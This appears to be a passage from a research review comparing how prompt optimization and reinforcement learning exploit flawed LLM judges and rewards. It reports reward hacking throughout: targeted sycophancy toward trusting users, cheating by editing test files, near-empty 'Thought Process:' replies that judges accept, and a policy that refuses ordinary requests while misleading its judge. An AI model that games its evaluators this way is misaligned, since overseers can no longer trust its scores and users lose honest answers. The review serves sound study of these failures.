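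*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested twenty models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. Each model judged pairs containing its own answers, in both orders. Eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4% for answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

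Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts every pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target, so a judge that always picks the longer answer has a baseline of 50%. If its own answers are the longer ones, it picks them 100% of the time and appears to have a strong self-preference, even though it would pick the same answers if another model had written them. The results still suggest that imitating a judge can backfire, since a policy that wrote like Claude Sonnet 4.5 might well get lower scores from that judge.

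A judge can also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used questions that the judge had answered worse than a reference model. They measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer, then subtracted the probability that it voted for another model's inferior answer when that answer replaced its own.

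| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, XSUM news summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 | 173 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 9.1 | 559 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
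| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |

*The excess is in percentage points. A selection from Roytburg and colleagues.*

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and in half of the experiments the remainder was no longer statistically significant. The reduction is less dramatic than it sounds, because a judge that votes at random would pick its own worse answer half the time, which counts as 50% self-preference before the subtraction and zero after it. The control may also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a related model, it may be almost as predictable to the judge as the judge's own answer, and the subtraction would then remove a preference for familiar text.

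Self-preference therefore seems to be real in some judges, absent or reversed in others, and much smaller than the raw win rates imply.

### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested the first explanation on news summaries. When shown two summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them.

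Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. The fine-tuning taught the models to pick their own summary when asked which one they had written, which could also lead them to pick it when asked which one is better. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so the correlation is less likely to be a side effect of the recognition training. But fine-tuning also made the models' choices more confident, which could push both measures away from 50% together. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own.

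The most direct evidence for recognition comes from an experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues told the judges which model had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name. On the other, swapping the names made no clear difference. Judges don't normally see the author's name, but a policy could add a line crediting the answer to the judge's model. A prompt search could easily try this too, though none of these studies did.

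To test the second explanation, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model would have predicted most of the words in a text. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of six judges favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers, also responded to perplexity more than people did. The analysis left out GPT-4, which had the largest measured self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable.

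Awuni and colleagues found the same link across families. Judges gave each token a typical probability of about 50% in text by another model in their family, compared with 25% in text from other families. Controlling for this predictability in a regression reduced the effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because predictable text may share other features that judges favor. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that self-preference is also influenced by the answer's style and the data used in the judge's later training, both of which would also affect how predictable the text is to the judge.

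There is better evidence that a judge favors text like its own because the text is familiar than because the judge recognizes it as its own. Familiarity is also easier to exploit, because a policy only has to use wording that the judge would have used.

### Reaching the judge's wording without naming it

A prompt can exploit a judge's preference for detailed answers by telling the policy to "answer in detail." Telling it to "write what this judge would find predictable" is much less useful, because the policy can't see the judge's probabilities and may know little about its style. If the policy and the judge are the same model, the policy's ordinary wording is already familiar to the judge, so the instruction may gain nothing. A developer could have the judge's model paraphrase every answer, but a search over the policy's instructions wouldn't normally find that change to the system.

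An optimizer that gets repeated feedback doesn't need a description of the judge's style. In each round, it can keep a few terms or phrases that scored well. If the judge also explains its scores, the explanations give the optimizer samples of the judge's wording.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used the same model as author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, which the author model used to revise it. Three people rated each version on the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the judge's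 scores and the human ratings both kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated and the human ratings improved in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The revisions had replaced human writing with GPT-3.5's own, so a preference for its own text should have raised these scores too. The gap between the judge and the human raters was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. Shared conversation history is therefore a more likely cause of the gap than self-preference. Pan and colleagues never tried a different model as the author, so the experiment can't show whether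 using one model for both roles matters.

### A prompt that adopted the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer that found a judge's preferred wording in production. An agent reviewed contract clauses and explained any violation it found, and a judge decided whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer changed the agent's prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

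The earlier edits had not pointed the optimizer towards these terms. The verdicts on failed cases were enough to suggest which words were missing, so the optimizer didn't need an instruction to write like the judge.

Some of the gain may have been deserved, though Wahi treats all of it as camouflage. In another example, a judge of the same kind rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, the original 23.1% was too low, and the boilerplate helped some sound explanations pass. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, so it can't be used to tell whether any of the gain was deserved.

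The number of explanations counted also probably changed between the two measurements, which could account for part of the rise. A fixed set would need at least 65 cases to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, and most of Wahi's test suites have fewer than 20. All the pass rates come from single runs, and the paper is one author's field report rather than a controlled experiment.

The case is good evidence that prompt search can exploit a judge's preference for particular words, but weaker evidence about self-preference. The agent and the judge came from the same model family, but Wahi did not test an unrelated judge, which might have rewarded the same terms. In his comparative framework, Wahi counts the case as exploitation of a judge but does not claim that it shows a full overoptimization curve.

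### Training on a judge's own taste

If the familiarity explanation is right, the reweighting formula predicts what reinforcement learning would do. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's true quality, q(y), plus λ times the logarithm of J(y), the probability that the judge itself would have written that answer. The ideal policy is then proportional to

π₀(y) × J(y)^(λ/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

Training multiplies the original policy by the judge's own distribution raised to the power λ/β. For example, the original policy might use the first of two equally good wordings 80% of the time and the second 20%, while the judge would use the first 20% of the time and the second 80%. If λ equals β, the trained policy uses each wording half the time. If λ is twice β, it uses the second wording 80% of the time, as the judge would.

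In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, scores them as a judge and trains on the resulting preferences, and the updated model then repeats the process. The judge and the policy begin with the same distribution, so the bonus makes the model's most common wording even more common rather than moving it towards an outside style. The answers would become more alike but no better. With λ equal to β, a wording that the model used 80% of the time rises to 94% after one round. After a second round, it reaches 99.6% if the updated model is also the judge, or 98.5% if the original model remains the judge.

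These numbers follow from an assumed bonus and an ideal optimizer. They show how self-rewarding training could amplify self-preference, but they do not measure it. A model that initially disfavoured its own text, as nine of the twenty did in Yang, Hu and colleagues' test, might move the other way.

Preference leakage can arise even when a policy isn't trained on the judge's reward. Awuni and colleagues use the term for an overlap between the source of a policy's synthetic training data and the judge that evaluates it. For example, a developer might fine-tune a policy on answers written by one Qwen model and then score it with another. The policy may pick up Qwen's wording by imitation, and the judge may overrate it because of that wording. A high score from this judge would not show that the policy had learned to exploit a reward.

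The 6.7-point preference for relatives is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval, which gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. But Awuni and colleagues tested existing members of each family. They did not train a policy from outside the family on a relative's answers, and such a policy may resemble the judge less.

Panickssery and colleagues measured a rise in self-preference after training, but they trained the judges to recognize text the judges had written. None of the studies described here trained a policy on verdicts from itself or a related model and then checked whether the policy's wording moved towards the judge's. To test this, the training judge and unrelated judges would need to score answers from before and after training. If the training judge's scores rose more, the probabilities it assigns to the text of the answers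 could help show whether familiar wording was responsible.

None of these studies compared prompt search with reinforcement learning on this bias either. In Wahi's case, prompt search found the terms a judge favours, while the argument that reinforcement learning can exploit this bias is based on the formula.

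## What happens when both methods optimize the same flawed score?

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) ran prompt search and reinforcement learning on the same evaluator, which none of the experiments described so far did. Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks in which a policy could earn more reward by behaving badly, then optimized each reward with GEPA, the prompt-search method described earlier, and with reinforcement learning. Both methods learned the planted exploits, but they differed in how much reward they reached and in how easily a person could read what they had learned.

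### Three tasks with a planted flaw

Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake Python script that seems to grade the response. The proxy score rewards the policy for picking the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer when there isn't. Suppose each question is scored 1 or 0, and the policy would answer 80% correctly without hints. If it ignores the hints, its proxy score is about 0.4 and its true quality is 0.8. If it follows every hint, its proxy score rises to 0.9 and its true quality falls to 0.4.

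In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, and notes from earlier conversations show whether each user tends to follow an AI's advice uncritically. The reward favours confirming the beliefs of trusting users and refuting those of skeptical ones, so a policy that agrees with everyone gets less reward than one that distinguishes between the two groups.

In Word Chain, the policy writes a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"). It also has to criticize its own links, and a language-model judge that reads these criticisms may reject a link if they mention a weakness. The policy can therefore raise its score by describing every link as sound. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to the judge biases in the earlier sections, because the reward for overconfidence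 depends on how the judge reads an answer. In the other two, Biddulph and Carroll wrote the reward for bad behaviour directly into the scoring.

### Reading the exploit

To compare the two methods fairly, Biddulph and Carroll looked at prompted and trained models that used the exploit about equally often. They checked whether GEPA's optimized prompt described the exploit, and whether the policy trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. In all three tasks, policies trained to similar exploit rates mentioned it less consistently.

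One of the optimized prompts for Targeted Sycophancy tells the policy to look through the notes for signs of trust. The policy should call the user's suspicion a delusion if the user consults doctors or lawyers or checks facts, but confirm it and cite security reports or quantum effects if the user acts on advice without review. The trained policies sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

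Prompt search can therefore learn to agree selectively. This had seemed doubtful because the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' work scored agreement higher on only a minority of questions. But the notes in this task contain a visible clue about when to agree, and the rule fits in a few lines. Ordinary questions may offer no such clue.

The design of the comparison also favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which the policy can exploit the reward without reasoning, since copying a hint or leaving out a criticism takes no planning. They note that exploits in programming tasks usually need planning and are easier to detect in the chain of thought. The gap between prompts and reasoning would probably be smaller on those tasks.

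How often a trained policy mentions an exploit also depends on its earlier training. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* first trained models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, had influenced them. It then ran reinforcement learning on tasks where other cues pointed to wrong answers that earned high reward. Afterward, the models acknowledged the cues up to 94% of the time, compared with 10% and 1% for two comparison groups. Silence about an exploit is therefore common after reinforcement learning, but developers can reduce it by training models beforehand to acknowledge such cues.

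A readable prompt can also mislead. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt called for heavy bold type, no section headers and a deeply serious tone. Biddulph and Carroll's automatic method for cutting whatever doesn't contribute to the reward removed all of those style rules but kept the rule for sorting users. An instruction in an optimized prompt is therefore only a clue to what the evaluator rewards, and confirming it requires deleting the instruction and measuring the score again.

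### Deleting the exploit

A developer who finds an exploit in a prompt can delete the lines that contain it and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization and had a language model do it. Sanitization generally lowered the proxy score, raised true quality and made the policy use the exploit less often. In the Targeted Sycophancy example, the sanitized prompt instructs the policy to cite the lack of scientific evidence, attribute the user's suspicion to stress or fatigue, and suggest therapy. The policy now responds this way to every user, although the reward had favored doing so only with skeptics.

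Deletion sometimes left traces of the exploit behind. In Hinted MMLU, one leftover line described the policy as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. The policy copied the answer from the fake script more often with this line in the prompt, although the line doesn't instruct it to. In Targeted Sycophancy, a list of suggested jargon that included "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the policy confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of exploitative answers can have the same effect. Even with such leftovers, the policy used the exploit less than under the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch most leftovers, since each run produces only one prompt to inspect.

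An innocent-looking prompt needs to be tested as well as read, because a reviewer who had never seen the reward might well approve leftovers such as a list of technical terms.

Reinforcement learning can also tie an exploit to a removable piece of text. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained policies on arithmetic puzzles where they could cheat by changing the test file. During training, it added a sentence to the prompt that alluded to passing the test perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time with that sentence, and cheating almost disappeared when the experimenters removed it after training. The exploit was in the weights, but the policies had learned to use it only when the sentence was there. A developer has to plan for this before training, but can sanitize an optimized prompt after discovering the problem. The flaw was in a programming test, so the result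 may not carry over to a judge's preferences, which rarely depend on any one sentence in the prompt.

An optimized prompt can also help a developer repair the reward. For Hinted MMLU, the obvious repair is to remove accidental hints from the questions, and for Word Chain, it is to strip the policy's comments before the judge reads the chain. These repairs would remove the exploit for any method that later optimizes the reward. The prompts also revealed parts of the reward that were not exploits. In Targeted Sycophancy, the prompts often included advice to send skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the scoring rules gave credit for suggesting that these users talk to a human.

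### Why the prompts earned less reward

In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. In the GEPA paper, Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. On HoVer, a fact-checking task, GEPA's lead was similar whether GRPO changed all the policy's weights or only a small add-on. The two findings need not conflict, because the GEPA paper tested ordinary tasks, on which a good prompt can help a great deal. It also used limited budgets, which can favor a method that learns quickly from a few attempts even if another method would eventually score higher.

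The shortfall has two likely explanations. GEPA may miss a prompt that would be good enough, because it makes a few large changes to the prompt while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights. Or no prompt may be good enough, because some of what the trained policy does is hard to put into words.

Biddulph and Carroll have some evidence for the first explanation. They trained a "teacher" model with reinforcement learning on the same task and showed its answers to the model that rewrites GEPA's prompts. The resulting prompts earned more reward, even when GEPA was given the teacher's answers without its reasoning. If the only limit had been what words can express, better examples could not have helped. Some of the gap remained, though, and either cause could explain it. The paper's abstract says the combination has the performance advantages of reinforcement learning and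 the readability of prompts, which overstates how well the prompts perform.

The teacher also changes what a developer can learn from a prompt. GEPA on its own can reveal an exploit before anyone trains on the reward. With a teacher, the training has already happened, and the prompt explains what the teacher learned. The explanation may be good, but the two methods did not find the exploit independently.

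### How much of the agreement was built in

Biddulph and Carroll planted the exploits themselves and could describe each one in a sentence or two, so a model that rewrites prompts could describe them too. The exploits also affected a large share of the examples, at least in Hinted MMLU, where every second question had a hint. Exploits that are common and easy to describe are easy for either method to find. The experiment shows that prompt search and reinforcement learning can converge on a prominent, describable flaw. Agreement on small flaws that nobody planted would be much stronger evidence of convergence, but these tasks were not meant to test for it.

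The starting policy also affects whether the optimized prompt reveals the exploit. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the policy to explain the strength of each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The policy often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so it already benefited from the exploit. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction for this, and the optimized prompt didn't necessarily mention it. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The policy then started out honest, so the exploit had to come from the optimized prompt.

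A developer can't always arrange this, because many chat models already write long, formatted answers. If a judge overvalues length, a GEPA prompt for such a model might contain nothing about length, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the judge has no length bias. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point could still make the answers longer. Testing whether the judge overvalues features already common in the unoptimized policy's answers would catch some of these cases.

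A single prompt is also one result of a partly random search. Running GEPA several times with different random seeds would show whether it finds the same exploit each time.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Biddulph and Carroll matched the two methods by how often the policies used an exploit. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same number of attempts and counted what each found. They used SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration.

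The policy reads a regulation, its own role and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes a plan. In one environment, it plays an airline passenger who gets one point for each dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. Gemini 3 Flash acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions, works out the consequences using rules hidden from the policy, and adds up the points. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule to close it. In reinforcement learning, a plan that breaks one of these new rules gets no reward. Any other plan's reward is its rank among the round's six plans, scaled from 0 to 1, plus 1 if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it doesn't.

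For the 32 historical environments, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that had later closed loopholes. Recall is the share of these amendments for which a method rediscovered the loophole. The 20 synthetic environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the 20 fictional ones move the same loopholes to invented worlds. Each method could write 60 plans per environment:

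- Best-of-n drew all 60 from the fixed policy in one pass and never saw the new rules.
- Iterative prompting used the same fixed policy but added the new rules to its instructions as they accumulated.
- EvoPrompt had a language model combine and alter high-scoring plans, and kept the best results.
- Reinforcement learning drew six plans in each of ten rounds and updated the weights after each round.

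SocioHack used EvoPrompt, a method designed to evolve prompts, to evolve the plans themselves. Its iterative prompting changed the instructions only by adding rules. Neither method searched for better instructions as GEPA does, so SocioHack compares reinforcement learning with other ways of searching for answers and provides little evidence about prompt search in this report's sense.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional | Precision, historical |
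|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 | 84.34 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 | 79.32 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 | 78.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 | 90.85 |

*Recall in percent on each set. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that match a removed amendment. From Liu and colleagues.*

On the historical rules, reinforcement learning had the highest recall and precision. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per environment, or 320 in total, in which case reinforcement learning would have rediscovered 196 loopholes and best-of-n 172. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to the weight updates, which they say kept moving the policy towards loopholes it had not yet tried.

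The numbers only partly support this. With the first strategy each method discovered, reinforcement learning already had a recall of 44.4%, compared with 33.8% for best-of-n. That lead of 10.6 points is larger than the final lead of 7.5. If the first discovery usually came in the first round or two, the weights had barely changed by then, and something other than training must explain part of the difference. A single plan can also count many times. One for the airline passenger combined hidden-city tickets, carry-on luggage and several other tricks, and matched nine of the ten amendments.

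On the fictional rules, reinforcement learning fell 8.5 points behind best-of-n, a deficit slightly larger than its lead on the historical ones. On the synthetic rules, it nearly tied with EvoPrompt and led best-of-n by 7.8 points. Liu and colleagues explain that the planted sets concentrate the opportunity around one loophole, so every method finds most of it early. This explains why the lead would shrink, but not why best-of-n would come first on the fictional set and last on the synthetic one, when both contain the same loopholes. Reinforcement learning had the largest share of strategies that matched no known loophole, at 32.6% on the fictional set. Some could be new discoveries and others bad plans. Liu and colleagues say that such strategies need a feasibility check, and their judge gave reinforcement learning an average feasibility of 1.9 out of 4 on the fictional set.

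Liu and colleagues also highlight a 25-fold gap between reinforcement learning and iterative prompting in a social media environment. Iterative prompting reached at most 720 points there, so reinforcement learning must have reached about 18,000. The environment awards points by number of views, so one plan with a huge audience can multiply the total. Across all the historical rules, reinforcement learning's recall was only 1.4 times that of iterative prompting. Wahi cautions more generally that a result in one setting does not show which method is better in every setting.

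A policy trained only on the historical rules did better on the planted sets than policies trained on those sets directly. Its best checkpoint led by more than 15 points on both sets, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. But it was also trained on many more plans, so the budgets were no longer equal. The fixed-policy methods started from scratch in every environment, so they could not use anything learned in another. A prompt optimized across many regulations might also have accumulated general advice about loopholes.

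### What carries over from regulations to judges

A SocioHack plan scores well because the written rules allow it, whereas a padded answer scores well because a judge overrates it. Liu and colleagues argue that their policy exploited the rules and not the simulator's biases, since the policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. This is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning can push a policy towards high-scoring plans even if the policy can't predict the scores. Stronger evidence is that people accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's readings of the plans as reasonable.

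SocioHack's recall figures count distinct loopholes, so they can't be converted into amounts of padding or flattery. Each loophole soon leads to a new rule, whereas an ordinary judge stays the same throughout optimization, so a policy can keep exploiting one bias. The damage then depends on how far the policy takes that bias, which SocioHack doesn't measure.

The ranking of the methods may partly carry over to language-model judges. If a judge's score combines many small preferences and the developer corrects some of them along the way, the judge resembles the historical rules, where there were many loopholes and the easy ones kept closing. Reinforcement learning did best on those rules, and telling a fixed policy about the new rules did worst. A judge with a single strong bias, such as a large bonus for length, is more like the planted sets. But those sets give no consistent ranking, since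 best-of-n beat reinforcement learning on the fictional rules and lost to it on the synthetic ones.

The safeguard results generalize less well. On three historical environments, recall averaged 0.70 without a KL penalty and between 0.67 and 0.73 with one, depending on its strength. But training lasted only ten rounds, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter. The penalty could have more effect on a longer run against a judge.

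### Reinforcement learning that writes prompts

GEPA and ordinary reinforcement learning search for improvements in different ways, and they also store them differently, GEPA in text and reinforcement learning in model weights. Either difference could be responsible when the two methods behave differently.

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods by using reinforcement learning to train a small model to write preambles, which are instructions that precede the user's question. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, read the preamble and answered the question. Cohere's Command R+ then scored the answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the preamble, and the small model received that score as its reward.

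Training compared two preambles for the same question. Ideally, it would shift the log-odds of writing one rather than the other by the difference in their scores divided by β, as in the earlier reweighting formula but with preambles in place of answers. The policy that answers the user can still do only what some preamble can make it do.

| Answering model | No attack | Verbosity attack | Best fixed attack | Trained preambles |
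|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.31 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.86 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 7.89 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

*Scores from Command R+ on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The best fixed attack is the strongest of five known ways to exploit judges. From Alazraki and colleagues.*

The trained preambles beat every fixed attack, although for Llama 3.1 70B the margin was within the reported uncertainty. Accuracy did not improve with the scores. It was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them, and expert annotators rated the two sets of answers almost identically. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that better structure and presentation raised the scores, so this exploit is like those in the section on formatting.

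The preambles also raised scores from judges that weren't used in training: from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude. The verbosity attack lowered all three judges' scores. Reinforcement learning evidently produced preambles that exploit a weakness these judges share, one that padding alone doesn't trigger.

Most of the exploit would probably fit in a single reusable prompt. Alazraki and colleagues also tested preambles that the writer produced from generic instructions or from only a start-of-text marker. These still beat all the fixed attacks, so the advantage didn't depend on tailoring each preamble to its question.

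Preambles trained on the judge's score can be readable or meaningless. One from Command R7B tells the model to read the question carefully and watch for hidden nuances, while one from Llama 3.1 8B turns into long strings of meaningless letters that would tell a developer nothing. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them in ordinary English and nothing in the process rewards it for doing otherwise. Training the writer on the judge's score can reward unreadable text. The meaningless letters never reach the judge, and a detector that looks for unnatural text missed 90% of the answers written with trained preambles, compared with 4% of those that used a universal attack phrase.

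Biddulph and Carroll suggest closing the gap in reward by using reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes GEPA's prompts. They don't expect GEPA to produce unreadable prompts unless someone specifically trains the writer to do so. But in the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues, one of the writers produced unreadable preambles although nobody had asked for them. A developer who wanted both the extra reward and a readable prompt would have to reward readability too, or use a strong KL penalty to keep the writer close to its original style.

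*RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts for a separate task model, which the developer may only be able to query. It argues that search methods such as GEPA are limited by the model that proposes changes to the prompt. If training improves that model, the model may find more of a judge's biases as well as more useful instructions.

The methods also receive different feedback. The preamble writer learned from the scores alone, whereas GEPA's writer also reads the answers. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a method can express, how efficiently its optimizer finds them, and the information it receives. A fair test of whether the optimizer or the use of prompts limits the reward would compare GEPA, a trained prompt writer and direct training of the policy, using the same judge, answering model and number of attempts. If the trained writer matched the policy's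 reward but GEPA did not, GEPA's search would be the limiting factor. If both prompt methods fell short, the limit would more likely be what a prompt can make a fixed model do.

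## Which exploits has only one of the two methods found?

Some exploits have so far turned up only in reinforcement learning, and others only in searches that didn't change the policy's weights. In most cases nobody ran both methods on the same evaluator, so the other method might have found the same exploits.

### Near-empty answers that a judge accepted

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an exploit they noticed when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each one with the known answer and replied yes (a reward of 1) or no (a reward of 0). During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the original policy surged despite a small KL penalty.

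The policy had stopped answering questions. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were other opening phrases with nothing after them. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

Zhao and colleagues then wrote ten replies of their own that contained no answer and gave them to other judges, using five sets of questions. Four of the replies were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution", some in other languages. A judge that accepted any of them was therefore wrong.

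| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

*False-acceptance rates in percent. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set of questions. From Zhao and colleagues.*

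These models are now at least a generation old, so the rates may not describe current judges. The weakness also affected large models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty replies about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the school math problems in GSM8K. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation probably covers only part of the problem. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the larger model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

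Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 graded examples from earlier work. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies, none of which had appeared in its training data. A judge trained without the fragments accepted 1.1%, so ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of the improvement over the general model. Agreement with people was nearly the same for both judges, at 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The test used fixed replies, so a policy trained against the new judge might still find a weakness that the test did not cover.

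Training drew attention to this exploit, but using it requires no training. To find more phrases, Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of their openings. The six new phrases they tested fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time on GSM8K. Su's accidental SimpleQA exploit also worked partly without training.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more elaborate exploit in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They compared judges that output a score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as non-reasoning judges and models with 1.7 to 8 billion as reasoning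 judges. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate what the reference judge wrote before each score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used each small judge to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored the trained policies on 1,000 held-out questions.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary overoptimization. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it. The fall also occurred with a KL penalty at each of the four strengths tested, and with a separate rubric for each question, written by the reference judge.

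The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained on them also received rising scores from the reference judge. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read about 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low marks to answers crafted to win high ones, and several attempts to improve the instructions failed.

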